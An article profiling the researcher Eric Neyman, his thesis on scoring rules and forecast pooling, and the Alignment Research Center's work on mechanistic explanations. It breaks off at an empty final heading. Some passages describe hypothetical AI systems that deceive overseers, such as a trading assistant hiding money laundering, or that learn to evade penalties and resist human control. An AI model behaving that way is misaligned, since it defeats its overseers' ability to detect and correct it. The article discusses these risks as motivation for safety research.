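# Eric Neyman's career and work, from forecasting theory to AI alignment

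## Career from Columbia to the Alignment Research Center

Eric Neyman is a theoretical computer scientist who studies how to reason well under uncertainty. His doctoral thesis at Columbia University examined how to pay experts so that they report honest probabilities, and how to combine several people's forecasts into one. He then joined the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose researchers look for mathematical explanations of what neural networks do. He also writes a blog, Unexpected Values, and has urged readers to donate to particular political candidates.

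Few people have done serious work in both forecasting theory and AI alignment, but the two fields are more closely related than they seem. A forecaster who cannot see all the evidence and a researcher who cannot follow every multiplication inside a large network both have to settle for a defensible estimate. Much of Neyman's work is about what makes such an estimate defensible.

### Early research and the Columbia doctorate

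Neyman worked on number theory and auctions before he turned to forecasting. The publications on his site go back to 2015 and include two mathematics papers with Jackson Bahr, Yujin Kim and Gregory Taylor. One appeared in an undergraduate journal in 2018, and the other, also co-written with Liljana Babinkostova, appeared in the Journal of Number Theory in 2019. That same year he published a paper on auctions with Matt Weinberg and three others at FOCS, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science. It concerns how much two bidders must communicate to find a good way to divide a set of items between them.

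Weinberg was Neyman's undergraduate mentor. In his thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) credits Weinberg's class on economics and computing with drawing him into research, and their joint research with leading him to graduate school. He calls another project, coauthored with Weinberg and George Noarov, instrumental in his choice of thesis topic. That project dealt with proper scoring rules, formulas that pay forecasters based on their forecasts and the outcomes, designed so that forecasters maximise their expected pay by reporting their true probabilities.

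Neyman first spent about a year on other topics, mainly auction theory, before he noticed that nearly all the questions he found most fascinating involved reasoning about knowledge or uncertainty under some constraint. He called these problems "algorithmic Bayesian epistemology". Bayesian epistemology treats beliefs as probabilities that a person revises as evidence comes in. "Algorithmic" refers to theoretical computer scientists' habit of looking for the best solution that someone could actually carry out, rather than the best solution in principle.

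As a first-year undergraduate, Neyman read a blog post by the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson about Aumann's agreement theorem, which holds, roughly, that two rational people who start from the same assumptions cannot knowingly go on disagreeing. Neyman suggests in the acknowledgements that Aaronson may have inspired the whole direction of the research.

Tim Roughgarden, who supervised Neyman's doctorate, worked in a neighbouring area. His subjects include the "price of anarchy", a measure of how much a system loses when each of its members acts selfishly. In a blog post, *My thesis (Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology) explained in more depth* (2024), Neyman wrote that the thesis topic was not Roughgarden's focus, but that his advice still helped a great deal because he knows nearly all of theoretical computer science and saw connections that Neyman would have missed. In the thesis acknowledgements,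 Neyman also mentions Roughgarden's advice on communication and support for his interests outside graduate school. Roughgarden co-authored four of the seven technical chapters. A fellowship from the US National Science Foundation paid for Neyman's research throughout the doctorate.

### A year away and a job at ARC

In the summer of 2021, Neyman began to think about what to do after graduate school. He had a good sense of only two careers, quantitative finance and academia, and judged this "woefully inadequate" for deciding how to spend 80,000 working hours. So he planned a year off to try other things, and announced the plan in *My bargain with the EA machine* a month before the year began. EA stands for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. His list of things to try included alignment theory, empirical alignment work,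 philosophy, forecasting and politics. He meant to decide in 2023.

During his year away, he went to ARC, where he first interned in 2022. In April and May 2023 he worked there on material that became the ninth and last chapter of his thesis. His internship lasted four or five months in total.

Neyman reported the outcome in a comment on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site. In the earlier post he had pictured his possible careers as the inside of an ellipse, so that past a certain point a more useful job would have to be less appealing. He now wrote that the options were really a cloud of random points that only looks like an ellipse, and that one of them, ARC, had happened to fall in the top-right corner, making it both useful and appealing. For his interests, he wrote, ARC had about the most intellectually interesting work in the world, and it was also "just about the most impactful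 place for me to work". He would be starting there full-time soon.

These reasons depend on his own skills and his own view of which work does good, and he attributed the result to luck. He did not argue in the comment that forecasting theory is unimportant, and he continued to describe his thesis topic as full of open questions that he hoped others would take up.

In the May 2024 post, Neyman also explained why alignment seemed to him worth the move. He wrote that developers train AI systems to produce outputs that look good to people, who cannot always tell whether an output is good or is bad in a way they have missed. He gave the example of a financial assistant that trades stocks, moves money and pays taxes. Its developers train it to turn a profit, subject to some basic checks for legal compliance. If the system finds a form of money laundering that the checks do not catch, its overseers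 will think it is doing a wonderful job. If they could formally explain why the system scores so well, they might be able to tell whether it did what they wanted or tricked them. Neyman called this a very surface-level account and said the theory was a long way from being put into practice. He still thought it was one of the most promising lines of research on some of the worst ways AI systems could be unsafe.

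His old and new subjects therefore overlap. The ninth chapter is about estimating how often a circuit will output a 1 by reading the circuit. This is again a problem of forming a belief under uncertainty, but here all the relevant facts are available and the difficulty is in working out what follows from them.

Neyman wrote that he rushed to graduate in seven semesters so that he could work on alignment. If those semesters ended in late 2023 and exclude his year away, he would have started the doctorate in autumn 2019. He defended his 373-page thesis in January 2024. By 10 May 2024, when he published the long blog post, he was an employee of ARC.

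### What ARC is trying to do

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, including systems so capable that people can no longer check their work. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who founded ARC in 2021, wrote that developers can penalise the bad behaviour they notice during training, but the system may learn to avoid the penalty rather than the behaviour. A sufficiently powerful system would then have a reason to stop people from noticing what it does or taking back control. Christiano estimated a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and offered ARC's approach as a backup plan for that case.

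One reader objected that this made no sense, since existing methods already fail to align existing systems. Christiano answered that he counts a method as breaking down only when developers can no longer use it to get competitive work out of a system without the system taking over. By that definition, today's methods have not broken down, though he also thinks a takeover could happen even if they never do, because developers apply them badly.

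A visitor who spent two weeks at ARC wrote in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) that it has a reputation for being unusually theoretical and abstract among organisations that work on AI alignment. ARC's central idea is the mechanistic explanation, an account of a network's behaviour that starts from the network's weights and structure and is good enough to predict the behaviour without running the network.

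A circuit that outputs 1 only when two random input bits are both 1 shows the difference. One way to find out how often it outputs 1 is to run it a thousand times and count, which will give something near 250. The other is to examine the circuit, see that each bit is 1 half the time and independent of the other, and multiply a half by a half. Both methods give about a quarter, but only the second gives a reason. Christiano's own example is far more complex. Anyone can give GPT-5.6, a language model from OpenAI, a batch of randomly generated mathematics problems and count how many it solves, but nobody can predict that rate by analysing how the model works.

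ARC plans to find mechanistic explanations for how a powerful network behaves in training, use them to predict how it will behave in new situations, and use those predictions to define a better loss function, the quantity that training is designed to reduce. Christiano says this depends on two assumptions. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely and which mathematicians and physicists mostly take for granted in their own fields. The second, to which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, so that if a training process can produce a behaviour, a similar process could produce its explanation.

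Overall, he puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. Including some smaller benefits, he expects the next few years of work to lower the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. These are his own guesses, in a post that also advertised jobs at ARC. The founder himself regards the project as a long shot, worth trying because the stakes are so high.

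### Colleagues and leadership

Christiano earned a doctorate in statistical learning theory at the University of California, Berkeley, and ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI before founding ARC. With Neyman and Mark Xu, he wrote the paper that set out ARC's early programme, on whether one can formalise reasoning that supports an estimate without proving it. He then left for government, where he was technical lead at the US AI Safety Institute and at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the federal standards agency NIST. By 22 July 2026 he was back as ARC's executive director, while still advising the Center one day a week. He planned to spend the following six months mainly on advancing the research agenda.

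Xu also co-wrote the work on which the ninth chapter of Neyman's thesis is based, with Christiano, Václav Rozhoň and Jacob Hilton, and later became an external collaborator of ARC.

Hilton led ARC while Christiano was away and is now its vice president of research. He trained in pure mathematics and has a doctorate in set theory from the University of Leeds. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors, says in *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* that he worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's ratings of its answers), scaling laws and interpretability.

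ARC narrowed its focus during Hilton's tenure. In 2025 Neyman wrote that the centre was making conceptual and theoretical progress faster than at any time since his first internship, mostly because its researchers had reorganised their work around one specific goal, outperforming random sampling.

### Neyman's position in 2026

It is unclear whether Neyman still works at ARC. In a copy of his website from 27 July 2026, he described himself as a researcher there, working toward an algorithm that learns explanations of surprising behaviours in neural networks. His profile on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people in AI safety, also gave ARC as his workplace in a copy from 25 May 2026. But ARC's team page does not include him in a copy from 20 September 2026. It lists Christiano, Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Mike Winer as the full-time researchers.

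The MATS site shows a similar change. MATS's *Eric Neyman*, a mentor profile from December 2025, lists him as an ARC researcher. By 18 August 2026, ARC's mentors in the programme were the same five people as on the team page. This is weaker evidence, since a researcher can stay at ARC without taking on students.

Neyman's descriptions of himself are not much help with exact dates because he tends to leave old ones up. His EA Forum profile still describes him as a graduate student at Columbia specialising in mechanism design, on the same page as the comment about his coming job at ARC. A copy of his LessWrong profile from April 2024, three months after the defence, described him as a third-year doctoral student, above comments in which he disclosed that he worked with Christiano at ARC. The line on his own site in July 2026 could also be out of date. An organisation has more reason to keep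 its staff list current, especially just after a change of director, but a list of full-time researchers would also leave out anyone who had gone part-time or become an outside collaborator.

Neyman was a researcher at ARC until at least late 2025 and probably into 2026. By 20 September 2026, ARC no longer listed him among its full-time researchers. Neither he nor ARC appears to have announced a departure or a new job.

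## The Columbia thesis on scoring and combining forecasts

Neyman's thesis is about how well people can form beliefs when they cannot use all the evidence. The textbook case, with a single test, is easy. If one person in a thousand has a disease, and a positive result is ten times as likely for people who have it, a positive result raises the probability from 0.1% to about 1%. With five tests, some of which tend to err together, the correct probability depends on how their errors are related, and a patient rarely has that data.

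Neyman sorts such obstacles into four kinds. People may lack information, as the patient does, or lack the computing power to work out what their information implies. They may not have time to tell each other everything they know. Experts may also have reasons to misreport what they know. He mostly leaves computing limits until the last chapter, because other researchers had already studied them heavily and he was looking for neglected questions.

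### Paying for honest forecasts

If you pay a weather forecaster in proportion to the probability she gave to whatever happened, you reward her for exaggerating. Suppose she believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. An honest report earns her 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54 on average, while claiming to be certain of sun earns her 0.70 on average.

Proper scoring rules remove that temptation because an honest report has a strictly higher expected score than any other. The best-known example is the quadratic rule, or Brier score. For a yes/no event, the outcome counts as 1 or 0, and the forecaster's penalty is the square of her error. If she believes the probability is p and reports x, her expected penalty is p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x², which equals (x − p)² + p(1 − p). Her report affects only the first term, which is zero only when x = p, so she minimises her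 expected penalty by reporting p.

Under the logarithmic rule, her score is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. Her expected score is p ln x + (1 − p) ln(1 − x), which is again highest at x = p.

For any proper rule, the expected score G(p) of an honest forecaster who believes p is a strictly convex function of p, meaning that its graph curves upward. If she believes p but reports x, her expected score is the height, at p, of the line that touches the curve at x. That line lies below the curve everywhere except at x, so lying lowers her expected score by the gap between the line and the curve at p. The mathematician Leonard Savage showed that, conversely, any strictly convex G gives a proper rule.

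There are therefore infinitely many proper rules, and they reward precision in different places. The logarithmic rule distinguishes sharply between 1% and 0.1%, while the quadratic rule treats them as nearly the same. Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg asked which rule gives an expert the most reason to do more research before answering, and found that the logarithmic rule is about 99% as good as the best possible rule. They presented the work at the 2021 ACM Conference on Economics and Computation (EC), and the project helped Neyman choose his thesis topic.

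### Quasi-arithmetic pooling

Suppose a meteorologist has to advise the governor of Florida on whether to evacuate Miami. Three weather models, which she trusts equally, put the chance of a direct hit by a hurricane at 10%, 25% and 70%. She could give the governor the ordinary average, 35%, but averaging is not obviously the right way to combine the forecasts.

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, argued that how forecasts are combined should depend on the scoring rule. Choosing a rule means judging which differences between probabilities matter, and it makes sense to apply the same judgement when combining forecasts.

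Their method uses g, the gradient of G. For a yes/no event, g(p) is the slope of the curve at p. It is also the amount by which the expert's score would be higher if the event happened than if it did not, so it measures how much the expert has riding on the outcome. Quasi-arithmetic (QA) pooling averages these stakes, then finds the forecast that has the average stake:

g(p*) = w₁g(p₁) + w₂g(p₂) + … + wₘg(pₘ)

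Here p₁ to pₘ are the experts' forecasts, the weights w₁ to wₘ add up to 1, and p* is the pooled forecast.

For the quadratic rule, g(p) = 2p − 1, which is a straight line, so averaging the stakes is the same as averaging the probabilities. For the logarithmic rule, g(p) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so averaging the stakes is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives a probability of about 31% for the hurricane. With more than two outcomes, one takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome and rescales the results to add up to 1. The two most popular scoring rules therefore lead to the two most popular ways of combining forecasts, a connection that Neyman and Roughgarden believed nobody had pointed out.

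If two equally weighted experts say 50% and 90%, their average forecast is 70%. Their odds are 1 to 1 and 9 to 1, and the geometric mean of 1 and 9 is 3, so logarithmic pooling gives odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. The logarithmic scores are as follows.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| First expert, 50% | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| Second expert, 90% | −0.105 | −2.303 |
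| Average of the experts' scores | −0.399 | −1.498 |
| Ordinary average, 70% | −0.357 | −1.204 |
| Logarithmic pool, 75% | −0.288 | −1.386 |

A report of 75% beats the experts' average score by about 0.11 whether or not the event happens. A report of 70% beats it by 0.29 if the event doesn't happen, but by only 0.04 if it does. Reporting 75% therefore gives the largest guaranteed gain.

This is a case of the max-min theorem. If a forecaster who knows nothing about the question hires experts and pays each one their score times their weight, her profit is her own score minus the weighted average of theirs. Neyman and Roughgarden proved that the QA pool is the only report that maximizes her worst-case profit. With this report, her profit is also the same for every outcome, and it is positive unless all the experts with positive weight agree.

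Part of the proof is by contradiction. Suppose some other report had a worst-case profit at least as high as the QA pool's. Since the QA pool earns the same profit in every outcome, the other report would have to score at least as well in every outcome. Then someone who believed p* could make the other report without lowering their expected score, which is impossible under a proper rule.

The best report depends on the scoring rule. Under the quadratic rule, a report of 70% beats the experts' average score by 0.04 whether or not the event happens, while a report of 75% would score about 0.03 worse than that average if the event did not happen.

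The experts can use the same trick. If both are paid by the logarithmic rule and secretly agree to report 75%, their total score goes up by about 0.22 whatever the outcome, and the person paying never learns that they disagreed. Chun and Shachter noticed this problem for two-outcome events in 2011 and asked whether any payment scheme could prevent it. In the fourth chapter of the thesis, Neyman and Roughgarden give one, in which each expert's pay also depends on the others' reports. Neyman leaves open whether any scheme can prevent broader kinds of collusion.

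The max-min theorem compares the meteorologist's pooled forecast with the experts' average score, so if the experts are all badly wrong, the pool can beat that average and still be badly wrong. Evidence that logarithmic pooling gives accurate forecasts has to come from data. Neyman cites a 2014 study by Satopää and colleagues in which it did better than averaging on real forecasts. That is useful evidence for logarithmic pooling, but the study came seven years before the theorem and did not test whether the pooling method should match the payment rule.

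One of Neyman's examples suggests why logarithmic pooling might do well. A monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing, and gives that bed a 0.04% chance and the others 49.98% each. Another expert does the same with the second bed. The monster is almost certainly under the third bed, but an ordinary average gives that bed only 49.98%. Logarithmic pooling gives it about 95%, because very low probabilities have much more influence than they have in an ordinary average. That influence is a weakness when an expert gives a very low probability carelessly.

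*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) builds on the theorem for kernel scores, a family of scoring rules that includes the quadratic rule. For these rules, the QA pool is the ordinary weighted average, and the paper gives an exact formula for the gain from pooling. In the quadratic example above, the gain of 0.04 is the variance of the two forecasts, so the gain is larger when the experts disagree more. This extends the mathematics but is not a test on real forecasters.

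### Learning whom to trust

Neyman and Roughgarden also showed how to learn the weights from experience instead of taking them as given. After each question, the aggregator can shift the weights a little in the direction that would have improved the score. With QA pooling, the pooled forecast's score is a concave function of the weights, so these small steps will not get stuck at a merely local peak. The score is not always concave in the weights when ordinary averaging or logarithmic pooling is used with a scoring rule that does not match it.

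Over T questions, the aggregator's total score is at most a constant times √T below the score it would have gotten with the best fixed weights. The bound on the average shortfall per question therefore shrinks as T grows, and is a tenth as large with 100 times as many questions. This holds even if an adversary picks the forecasts and outcomes. The comparison is demanding because the best mixture of experts, chosen in hindsight, can be much better than any single expert.

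The guarantee requires scores to stay within fixed limits, but logarithmic scores do not. An expert who gives a one-in-ten-billion chance to things that happen a tenth of the time can do unlimited damage to the combined forecast's score. In the sixth chapter of the thesis, Neyman and Roughgarden get a similar result for the logarithmic rule by assuming that the experts are calibrated, meaning that events they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. This assumption is plausible for some machine learning systems but less so for people.

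### Experts with overlapping evidence

When every expert gives the same forecast, QA pooling returns that forecast whatever the weights, and sometimes that is wrong. Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two experts each see one flip land heads, and each correctly puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 2/3. The right combined forecast is 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 3/4 if they saw different flips, because there have then been two heads.

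Forecasters call this adjustment extremizing. They combine the forecasts and then push the result further from the prior, which is the estimate one would make with no special information. How far to push depends on how much the experts' evidence overlaps, which the person combining the forecasts often doesn't know. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) therefore looked for methods that would do reasonably well however the evidence overlaps. They presented this work at EC in 2022.

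Nothing can be guaranteed about a combined forecast without some assumption about the experts' information. Suppose two experts each see a random bit, 0 or 1, and the question is whether the bits differ. Each expert can only say 50%, although together they know the answer. So Neyman and Roughgarden assume that the experts' information is substitutable, which means roughly that each additional piece is worth less the more one already knows. Their exact condition, projective substitutes, is somewhat stronger. It requires that if two groups of experts both learn one more piece of information, it does not become harder for one group to predict the other's estimate.

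They score a method by the share of the possible improvement over the prior that it achieves, measured by squared error. A score of 1 means doing as well as someone who knows everything the experts know and how to combine it. With two experts, trusting one at random guarantees 0.5. Averaging their forecasts guarantees 0.706, the best possible without knowing the prior. An aggregator who knows the prior can average the forecasts and extremize the result by the right amount to guarantee 0.760, also the best possible.

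For example, suppose US economic growth has averaged 3% a year and three models predict 3.5%, 1.5% and −1% for next year. The average prediction is about 1.3%. Extremizing by a factor of 1.5 moves the estimate to 0.5%. The theory recommends a factor that depends on the number of experts and approaches √3, or about 1.73, when there are many.

With seven experts, the guarantees fall to 0.143 for a random expert, 0.248 for averaging and 0.314 for extremizing. The standard of comparison is everything that all seven know, and seven numbers can convey only a small part of that, so the drop does not mean that adding experts makes forecasts worse. But a guarantee of less than a third is weak, and these results are better read as a reason to extremize than as a prediction of how well extremizing will work.

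Real data provide some support. Satopää and colleagues got good results by pushing the logarithmic pool about twice as far from the prior. Neyman reports that Jaime Sevilla, a forecasting researcher, tried this chapter's technique on forecasts from the website Metaculus and found it worked well. His trial is the closest thing to a direct test, though the theory assumes honest experts who share a prior and reason perfectly from their evidence, which real forecasters only approximate.

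### When agreement means accuracy

Experts could also talk until they agree, instead of having someone else combine their forecasts. In 2005 Aaronson proved that two people with the same prior can come close to agreement quickly by telling each other their estimates, updating and repeating. The amount they need to say does not depend on how much they know. But they may agree on something wrong. For example, the two experts with random bits both start at 50%, so they agree immediately without learning anything.

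*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) gives a condition under which two experts who nearly agree, however they came to agree, are both close to the estimate they would reach by sharing everything. The condition, called rectangle substitutes, is that one expert's information is worth no more to someone who already knows the other's than to someone who does not, whatever partial information about either has already come out. The paper appeared at EC in 2023.

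The theorem is less practical than it sounds because it guarantees a small error only when Alice and Bob agree very closely. For a quantity between 0 and 1, let ε be a quarter of the average squared gap between their estimates. Their average squared error, compared with the estimate they would reach by sharing everything, is at most 10 times the cube root of ε. For the theorem to guarantee a typical error of at most 0.1, their estimates would typically have to be within about 0.00006 of each other. This is a worst-case bound, so their actual error may be much smaller.

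Frongillo and colleagues describe the condition as quite strong, but they show that if it fails by at most δ on average, the bound on the error grows by only δ. They also see a connection to financial markets, where traders reveal part of what they know through prices. But real people do not have identical priors or update perfectly, so the theorem gives little reason to trust a committee just because its members agree.

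### Estimating what a circuit does

The ninth chapter is about estimating how often a circuit outputs 1. The algorithm Neyman had in mind, a special case of what ARC calls a heuristic estimator, would base its estimate on arguments about the circuit's structure. One of his first examples is a forecast aggregation problem, though the chapter looks quite different from the earlier ones.

Neyman considers circuits that check several conditions and output 1 if all of them hold. Each condition names three of the input bits and a value for each, and holds if at least one of those bits has its named value. A random input fails any one condition with probability 1/8, so with five conditions, a reasonable first guess for how often the circuit outputs 1 is (7/8)⁵, or about 51%. To improve on this, Neyman imagines one expert for each input bit, who knows only which values the conditions name for that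 bit. Each expert adjusts the first guess slightly, and because the experts' knowledge doesn't overlap, Neyman adds up their adjustments instead of averaging them. On 10,000 random circuits with ten inputs and five conditions, the estimates explained 78% of the variation in how often the circuits output 1.

These circuits are very simple, but Neyman wanted a method that could handle any circuit and any argument. He proposed two requirements. The first, linearity, is that the estimate for a circuit must equal the average of the two estimates made with one input fixed at 0 and then at 1. The second, respect for proofs, is that the estimate must be consistent with any proof the algorithm receives. For example, if it receives a proof that a circuit outputs 1 at most half the time, its estimate must not exceed a half, whatever other arguments it receives.

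Neyman found an efficient algorithm that meets both requirements. He also showed that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can meet both and always give estimates between 0 and 1. He was willing to accept estimates outside that range, even though negative probabilities are odd. He was more bothered that irrelevant arguments could easily change his algorithm's estimates, so he did not consider the algorithm a solution.

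## Research at ARC on explaining neural networks

The circuit problem in Neyman's thesis came out of a wider project at ARC. Mathematicians often have good reasons for believing a statement long before anyone can prove it, but there are no formal rules for such reasons as there are for proofs. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu asked whether such rules could exist.

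### Estimates that new arguments can revise

"Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" uses twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, as its main example. A random number between 1 and N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If you don't know how x being prime affects the chance that x + 2 is prime, you can multiply the two probabilities and expect about N/(ln N)² pairs of twin primes up to N. The presumption of independence, which the mathematician Terence Tao had already described, is the practice of multiplying probabilities like this until someone gives a reason not to.

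The same reasoning predicts just as many pairs of primes that differ by 1, but 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. For twin primes, parity raises the estimate, because if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. With all the known corrections, the estimate is about 30% above the first guess.

A heuristic estimator would be an efficient program that handles such arguments as a proof checker handles proofs. A proof checker stays neutral until it receives a valid proof. An estimator would always give a best guess, starting with a default and revising it as arguments came in. Christiano and colleagues listed six properties it should have:

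- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates.
- The estimate is consistent with any proof supplied.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing.
- The estimate of a product is the product of the estimates, unless an argument links the factors.

They knew of no estimator with all six. One simple candidate takes the best proven lower and upper bounds on a quantity and returns the midpoint. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything more about them. Exactly one of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) equals 1, so the four estimates should add up to 1. The midpoint method estimates each product as 1/2, for a total of 2.

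They did not require every new argument to improve the estimate, because a valid argument can make it worse. For example, the parity argument for twin primes, used alone, doubles the first estimate, but the fully corrected estimate is only 30% higher than the first.

The three authors thought they could find convincing heuristic arguments for more than 75% of the unsolved number theory problems listed on Wikipedia. But they warned against taking the figure too seriously, because without formal rules they could not tell how often equally convincing arguments might support false claims.

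Neyman's thesis chapter dealt with two of the six properties, for circuits. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), he, Hilton and other colleagues added the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If its estimate is 100, but the arguments it has received imply that its estimates for such questions are 10 too low on average, it should have given 110. Good forecasters follow the same rule by raising a probability today if they expect to raise it tomorrow.

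One version of the requirement, iterated estimation, is that an estimator's output given only some of the arguments should equal its current estimate of what it would output given all of them. Another, error orthogonality, is that the estimator's errors should be unrelated to its estimates, so that high estimates, for example, are not too high on average.

These are ways to judge an estimator, but building one is still the hard part. David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had come to doubt its plans. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi (2025) wrote that ARC had given lower priority to the general language of heuristic arguments to work on problems closer to neural networks. He thought that creating such a language would be a revolutionary achievement in mathematics, and that attempts so far had not made much progress.

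### The no-coincidence conjecture

ARC's plan also requires that explanations exist. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers wrote an essay on why mathematicians believe some unproved statements, such as that every digit appears equally often in π. He argued that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, there ought to be an explanation, though perhaps not a proof.

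In 2023 ARC's researchers turned this idea into a precise conjecture, which Neyman published in ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate can be undone, so different inputs always give different outputs. A reversible circuit C with 3n input bits and 3n output bits has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros.

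This would be an extraordinary accident. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If C shuffled its inputs at random, each of them would have a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing an output with the same ending. The chance that none of them does is about

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

For n = 10, that is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits do have property P because of their structure. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns n final zeros into n final ones.

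The conjecture is that there is a checking algorithm V that takes a circuit C and a string of advice s, runs in polynomial time (no more than some fixed power of the input's size), and meets two conditions:

- For every C with property P, there is an s, of length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no s makes V accept.

The advice is meant to point out the structure that gives the circuit its property. It doesn't have to be a proof, because V may also accept some circuits without the property. For example, a circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the rest with no visible pattern has about a 37% chance of having property P, by the same kind of calculation. V has to accept the circuits of this kind that have the property, and may be unable to tell them from the ones that don't.

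If the conjecture said 100% instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean, roughly, that every circuit that never outputs 1 has a short proof that it never does. Most complexity theorists think NP = coNP is false, and so do ARC's researchers.

They had tried easier versions first. In one, the surprising property was that a circuit always outputs 1, but V could check that well enough by running the circuit on a few random inputs. They proved another version, about counting triangles in random graphs, but concluded that the setting was too simple to be interesting.

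In a preface to the LessWrong version of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, Neyman wrote that ARC's belief in its overall agenda rests at least partly on the conjecture. A trained network performs far better than a random one, which is also a surprising fact about a computation. If such facts can be true for no reason, there may be no explanation for ARC to find. Neyman wrote that refuting the conjecture might lead ARC to change direction, unless the refutation only exploited a flaw in the conjecture's wording. A proof would help less, because a short explanation can exist but be too hard to find.

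The direct evidence for the conjecture is slight. Neyman reported that he and his colleagues had randomly generated small circuits with property P, and that looking at each one made it obvious why it had the property. He acknowledged that this does not settle whether the same is true of large circuits, and that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

One reader objected that most true statements about computations have no explanation shorter than checking them directly. Hilton replied that the conjecture does not cover ordinary coincidences. About a thousand statements can be written in 10 bits. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck and need no explanation. Property P is so unlikely that nobody should expect even one circuit to have it by luck. This reply addresses ordinary coincidences, but it does not show that extraordinary ones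 always have short explanations.

Matolcsi had a more specific worry about Gowers's principle, based on the Hadamard conjecture. The conjecture says that for every multiple of 4, a square grid with that many rows can be filled with 1s and −1s so that any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but nobody at ARC could find a simple argument for it. ARC was therefore more or less committed to believing that either the conjecture was false or everyone had missed a simple explanation. Matolcsi called this an awkward foundation for an alignment agenda.

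Nobody appears to have settled ARC's conjecture. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a follow-up post, proves that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies stronger versions of itself. Neyman suspects that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics are too weak to prove it, since it may be impossible to rule out that some circuit has property P by luck. He thinks it is more realistic to look for a particular V that seems to work.

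### Matching random sampling

For years ARC had no standard for deciding when an estimate was good enough. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), which Neyman wrote about work with five colleagues, proposes a standard called the matching sampling principle. Under this principle, an estimate deduced from a network's structure should be at least as accurate as one made by running the network on random inputs for the same amount of computing time.

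The intended use is in training. Developers would build a second AI system to detect catastrophic outputs from the one being trained, search for the kinds of inputs most likely to cause those outputs, and train the original system to avoid producing them. To do this, they would need to know how likely a catastrophe is, even when it is too rare to show up in tests.

Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that probability by random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, whereas estimating each condition's probability separately would take about 3 million in total, and fewer still if the analysis also explained why each condition is rare.

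The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true chance would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. An explanation therefore has to include any connections between the conditions. Neyman gives the example of a circuit that outputs 1 when x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and x₂ and x₃ are both 1. Each half has a 1/4 chance of being true, and multiplying the two gives 1/16, but the right answer is 1/8 because both halves share x₂.

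In the full principle, a network receives a context c and a random input x. Let μ(c) be its true average output in that context and V(c) the variance of its output. For any network there should be an explanation, not much longer than the list of the network's weights, that lets an estimator produce estimates G(c) such that

average of (G(c) − μ(c))² ≤ ε² × average of V(c)

where the averages are over random contexts. The right-hand side is the error one would expect from 1/ε² random samples, and the estimator may take about as long as running the network that many times. The contexts are there to prevent cheating. With only one question to answer, the "explanation" could simply be the answer.

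The estimator must also be mechanistic, a term Neyman could explain only by example. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a network with n input bits outputs 0 on average, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tried. Someone relying on sampling would conclude that it always outputs 1. A mechanistic estimator should estimate the average as 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the analysis implies that the other inputs behave like those 100. Without a definition of "mechanistic", nobody can prove or refute the principle in general, but researchers can test it on one kind of network at a time.

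People would not be able to read these explanations, which could be as large and obscure as the network. ARC hopes to build them during training, for no more than the cost of the training itself. Neyman called doubling the total cost a small price for avoiding catastrophe.

### Results for random networks

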